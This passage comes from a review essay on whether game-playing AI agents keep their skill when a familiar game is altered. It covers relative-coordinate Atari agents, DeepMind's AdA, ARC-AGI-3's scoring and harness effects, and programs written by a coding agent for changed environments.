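| Pong: invisible opponent | 13 → 14 | 17 → 17 |
| Space Invaders: no left shield | 513 → 530 | 735 → 622 |

The best evidence for ORBiT comes from Frostbite, where it kept most of its score while PPO with images lost most of its score. Both agents' scores collapsed in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent can know where a ghost is relative to the player without knowing the layout of a new maze. The overall figure is an interquartile mean, so a collapse in one game out of ten may barely affect it.

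The unchanged score in Freeway is also hard to judge. On another version with stopped cars, two of Blüml and colleagues' image-based agents made about 40 crossings. If the tunnel leaves the chicken an equally clear path, a player could make more than 32 crossings, so an agent that keeps its old score hasn't made full use of the easier road.

In Pong, both object-based agents with screen coordinates fell to about −20 when the opponent became invisible, while those with relative coordinates kept their scores. Relative coordinates may have prevented the shortcut, but the formula doesn't explain how. Subtracting the paddle's position from the opponent's and the ball's leaves their heights just as closely matched, so an agent could still follow the opponent. PPO with images also kept its score, although the image-based agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested in 2024 had fallen to the level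 of random play after the same change. Whether an agent learns the shortcut may therefore depend on details of its training that neither study isolates. A test with the lazy enemy would help clarify this, but it wasn't among the ten variations.

### How much does the anchor give away?

Someone has to choose the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues used the player in the Atari games and the ball in a table football simulation, where there are many figures to control. In the simulation, ORBiT won 49,927 of 50,000 goals against the transformer that used screen coordinates.

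To measure how much the choice matters, they built a game called Tag, in which the player chases one moving target among five distracting objects. They trained ORBiT with different anchors and counted its catches in 500 steps:

| Anchor | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Distracting object | 0.7 |
| None (screen coordinates) | 1.8 |

The landmark result is the most informative because it shows that ignoring shifts is not enough to produce the benefit in Tag. Positions relative to a landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, yet they helped no more than screen coordinates did. The agent improves when the input directly contains the quantity it needs, such as the direction from the player to the target. The person who chooses the anchor has already decided which object the relevant distances are measured from.

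The rule "measure from the player" is much less specific than instructions for how to play. It applied to all 13 Atari games and resembles the way people often describe where things are. But it is still task knowledge that the image-based agent didn't receive. Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the anchors by hand and suggest that future agents should learn to find them.

The agents also had perfect information about the objects. A program read each object's position from the game's memory and labelled its type, and could still do so if an altered game changed the object's appearance. An agent that had to find objects in the image might lose track of a recoloured ball, and subtracting coordinates can't restore an object the detector has missed. The published losses don't include this source of error.

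The anchor must also be present at every step, and discarding its screen position may hurt performance. ORBiT scored 13 in ordinary Pong, while the transformer with screen coordinates scored 18. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions. However, the simple network also scored 18 with relative coordinates, so the lack of absolute positions can't be the whole explanation.

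Like the HackAtari studies, this work comes mainly from Darmstadt. The result would be more convincing if another group repeated it on independently chosen variations, using objects detected from the image.

### Explicit models of the rules

An agent can also learn how a game works and then plan, instead of learning only which action to take. In principle, this makes some changes easier to handle. Suppose a model has separate rules for how the ball bounces and how the opponent moves. If the opponent starts to pause, the opponent rule becomes wrong, but the ball rule still predicts where the agent's paddle should be. A policy that chooses actions from the opponent's height has no separate ball rule to use instead.

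The Schema Network's scores on rearranged Breakout support this idea. But the network also received a list of objects, and the kind of rule it used suited a game in which objects touch and move. EMPA, the planning agent that learned new games at about human speed, had even more help from its designers.

Such systems can learn the rules of a particular game, but people have chosen what counts as an object and what a rule can look like. To find out how much this human input matters, researchers could give the same list of objects to a planning agent and to an agent without a model, train both on the original game and then change one rule. Blüml and colleagues recommend adding models of cause and effect to agents, but none of the agents they tested on simplified games planned with an explicit model.

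## Do agents that learn during the test, or start from pretrained models, do better?

The agents in the Atari studies learned one game from scratch, and the researchers then froze their weights. Other agents can learn during the test, and some start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. These agents can master an unfamiliar task with very little experience. It is much less clear whether they do well on their first attempt after a familiar task changes, and some evidence is discouraging.

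### An agent trained to learn

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the AI company DeepMind introduced an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA sees a three-dimensional world in first person, and it moves around and handles objects to reach a goal. Each task has its own rules. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. AdA receives a coded description of the goal, but may not receive all the rules. Some rules lead to dead ends by destroying objects it needs.

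AdA's weights stay frozen during a test, but its behaviour can change because it has a memory of about 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. It learned to use this memory through a form of meta-learning:

1. The training program picks a task and a number of trials, from one to six. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds.
2. After each trial, the program resets the world but leaves the agent's memory intact.
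3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the reward over all the trials. An experiment that earns nothing in the first trial can therefore still pay off, because the agent can use what it found out in later trials.
4. The program clears the memory before the next task.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of play, on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. The program kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of reward were furthest off, since large errors suggest that there is still something to learn, and trained AdA only on those. In a separate comparison, agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse, both on the first trial and on later ones.

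The type of memory also mattered. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in these tasks, while networks that could look back at specific past moments succeeded.

### The first trial and later trials

The DeepMind team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. They gave it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials and recorded its score in the last trial as a fraction of what AdA could earn after fine-tuning on the test tasks.

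With a single trial, which measures zero-shot performance, AdA did about as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to use repeated attempts had neither harmed nor improved its first attempt. With more trials, AdA's score rose on over 80% of the tasks. The second trial brought the largest gain, and scores kept rising up to the thirteenth, although AdA never had more than six trials in training.

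Larger networks and longer memories also helped AdA more when it had several trials than when it had one. Training on a larger pool of tasks raised its scores, which fits Cobbe and colleagues' finding that agents generalise better when they train on more levels.

An agent can do badly on its first trial in these tasks even if it generalises well. In one hand-made task, the player has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. Bringing the wrong pair together destroys something the player needs. If the rules are hidden, even a perfect player can choose the wrong pair. AdA tried different combinations when it had one or two trials. When it had eight, its last attempt was nearly as good as the fine-tuned agent's.

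In Freeway with stationary cars, by contrast, the screen shows everything a player needs to know, so an agent that has learned to cross roads shouldn't need a second attempt.

### AdA and people

The team also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the world works. Each person then attempted each test task with a fixed number of trials, and about 19 people on average attempted each combination of task and number of trials.

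This design avoids several problems in the HackAtari study. It separates people's first attempts from their later ones, has everyone practise on different tasks, and uses groups more than twice as large.

Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as fast on most tasks. Some people reported a delay between their key presses and the response on screen, which may have lowered their scores. A second analysis therefore divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum. Like HackAtari's performance change, this analysis compares improvement, not overall skill.

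The results support the claim that AdA improves about as quickly as people within this family of tasks. They don't show that it learns as efficiently over its lifetime, since it trained for at least a century and the people had 23 practice tasks. People also brought knowledge from outside the experiment, which helped in a task that requires using one object as a tool to move another. People could solve this task, but AdA, which had extremely rarely encountered such situations in training, couldn't.

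AdA's success therefore depends on training tasks in which the relevant features vary. An agent trained in the same way on road-crossing games would probably cope with stationary cars if traffic had sometimes stopped during training. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent that had seen only moving cars would cope.

### New games without instructions

A language model starts with far broader training than AdA, though very little of it consists of playing games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, introduced 135 puzzle games to test how such models learn. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until they do. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

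The designers avoided numbers, letters and recognisable pictures such as keys, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 and reserves the last 55 for its competition. The unpublished games are harder and use mostly different rules. Outside researchers have to rely on the public games, as *Schema* (2026) did, so their scores aren't comparable with the official ones.

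ARC Prize recruited its human players from the general public. A game could enter the benchmark even if only two of ten players solved it, so the claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

### How the score works

The score measures how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

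level score = (h / a)²

A model that matches the baseline scores 100%, and one that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%. A model scores zero on a level it doesn't finish. A model that takes fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115%. The paper's text gives this maximum, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. In an invented game with five levels, the calculation might be:

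| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 5 |

The average is (100 + 200 + 75 + 100 + 0) / 15, or about 32%, although the model finished four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, so a score of 32% doesn't mean a model solved 32% of them.

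To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that completes the level just within this limit scores 4% for it.

The human baseline comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks them by their number of actions and takes the middle person or, if there are two in the middle, the one who took more actions. The rules were stricter at launch, when, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and a model got no bonus for beating it. The easier baseline may explain why the reported score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% in March to 0.50% in the April version of the paper.

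Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length between moves without a penalty to its score, while the people had to finish within about 20 minutes.

### From under 1% to almost 100%

The best scores on ARC Prize's 55 test games rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
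| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Progress was slow at first. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Alberto gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, both released before GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each set-up in the table is a harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness in the September tests carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories to fit the model's input.

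At the same maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7%. Its weights were the same each time, so most of the difference comes from what it could retain from one move to the next. AdA's experiments led to the similar conclusion that an agent with frozen weights can learn a great deal during a test if its memory is good enough.

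OpenAI had reported the same effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. This is almost five times the official score of 7.8%, but OpenAI's title reports only a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same games.

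The choice of harness can also make progress look faster than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. With the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not software built specifically for these games. This seems reasonable if the goal is to measure how well a complete system learns. People also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

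With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is the reverse of the earlier results in which people learned new games with far less experience than agents. However, these games were turn-based puzzles with fixed rules, where quick reactions don't help. Astra's Standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

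### What the low scores measured

The early scores may have understated how well language models can infer rules. For *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based games, researchers made five extra games that imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, cleared every level of all five.

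The comparison is rough, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial and the public games are easier than those in the official test. But it suggests that part of the difficulty was understanding the grid. The Atari results on object lists also raise the possibility that an agent fails because of how the game is presented to it, even if it could learn the rules from a clearer description.

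An agent can make some progress on these games without a language model. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC Prize describes its method as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. Language models' low scores in March 2026 came from a different, larger set of games, so they don't show that the small network was better.

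### Did the models practise this kind of puzzle?

Companies can train on many games similar to the unseen ones. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its earlier benchmarks. In one test on those benchmarks, a Google model used the correct code numbers for colours, although the instructions never mentioned them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model in development after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. It also reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles run by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

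Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. If he is right, the problem resembles the one in the Atari studies, except that the model has specialised in a type of puzzle instead of a single game. But two games on one private benchmark are weak evidence, and Ning's results don't cover Astra.

Software written for the benchmark also gave uneven results. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the rest. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. According to the paper, neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the strategy carried over to one new game but not the other. ARC Prize nonetheless concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new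 ones.

### A new game is not an altered game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns a new game, not how much skill a player keeps when a familiar game changes. A player who has never seen a game has not learned any shortcuts from an earlier version that a change could break. Astra's score therefore can't show whether it would avoid the failures that PPO and DQN had.

The step from one level to the next is the closest thing to a variation. *VISTA* describes the levels of a game as sharing basic mechanics but adding new objects, layouts or restrictions, so a rule that worked on the first three levels may fail on the fourth. But the levels also get harder, so a drop in efficiency could come from the change or from the added difficulty, as with a lower score on a harder Atari mode. The designers could avoid this by adding a simplified copy of an earlier level, for instance with one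 obstacle removed, and comparing how people and models handle it.

Researchers could also give a language-model agent the Freeway test. They would let it play the ordinary game until its score stopped rising, stop the cars without telling it, and record its first game after the change separately. The game would have to pause while the model chose each move. They would run the test once with the agent's notes from the ordinary game and once without them. If the agent did worse with the notes, its earlier experience would be the cause.

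There is some reason to expect Astra to do well on an altered game. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a maze game with guards, it built separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. If the patrols stopped, only one of those programs should need changing. This would help in the first game only if Astra noticed the change quickly enough.

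### Programs written from a game's source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, come closer to testing altered tasks. They gave Codex, an OpenAI coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of a simulated environment (a "readable world model", in their terms) and asked it to write a program that would act there. Codex could test and revise the program, but during the final evaluation the program ran unchanged and without help from the language model. Because the program also received the same observations as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, it is comparable to a frozen policy.

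In Dynamic Obstacles, a game in which the player crosses a small grid while avoiding moving objects, the program succeeded every time in the original 8 by 8 room. The team then tried it in other rooms, first without changes and then after Codex had revised it once:

| Room | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 84% | 100% |
| 6 by 6, randomised layout | 15% | 100% |
| 5 by 5, randomised layout | 19% | 100% |

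Only the middle column is zero-shot. Codex didn't play in the new room before making the revision, but it read a description of the room and its source code, which gave it detailed information about the test.

The failures in the middle column occurred even though the original program didn't come from millions of games of trial and error. The team attributes such failures to assumptions that hold only in the original task. A coding agent can therefore write a policy that depends on accidental features of its task, just as a neural network can learn one. The study has no human scores or trained network for these rooms, so it can't show whether the change was easy for people or whether a network would have lost more.

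Changing how much of the room the program could see caused even larger drops. The original programs for four grid games succeeded every time with a view of 7 by 7 cells. With a 5 by 5 view or a view of the whole room, none succeeded more than about 11% of the time. The team attributes these failures to the new observation format, which the programs couldn't read correctly. One revision of the programs raised every success rate to at least 98%.

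Revisions were less reliable in combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft. The original program controlled eight soldiers against nine and won 85% of its battles. It couldn't run with other numbers of soldiers, because they changed the length of the observations. After one revision, the program won 94% of battles with ten soldiers against eleven, 14% with five against six and 0% with 27 against 30.

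A revision could make the program worse. When the soldiers in the original scenario could see further, the unrevised program won 98% of its battles, but it won 71% after Codex revised it for the longer sight range.
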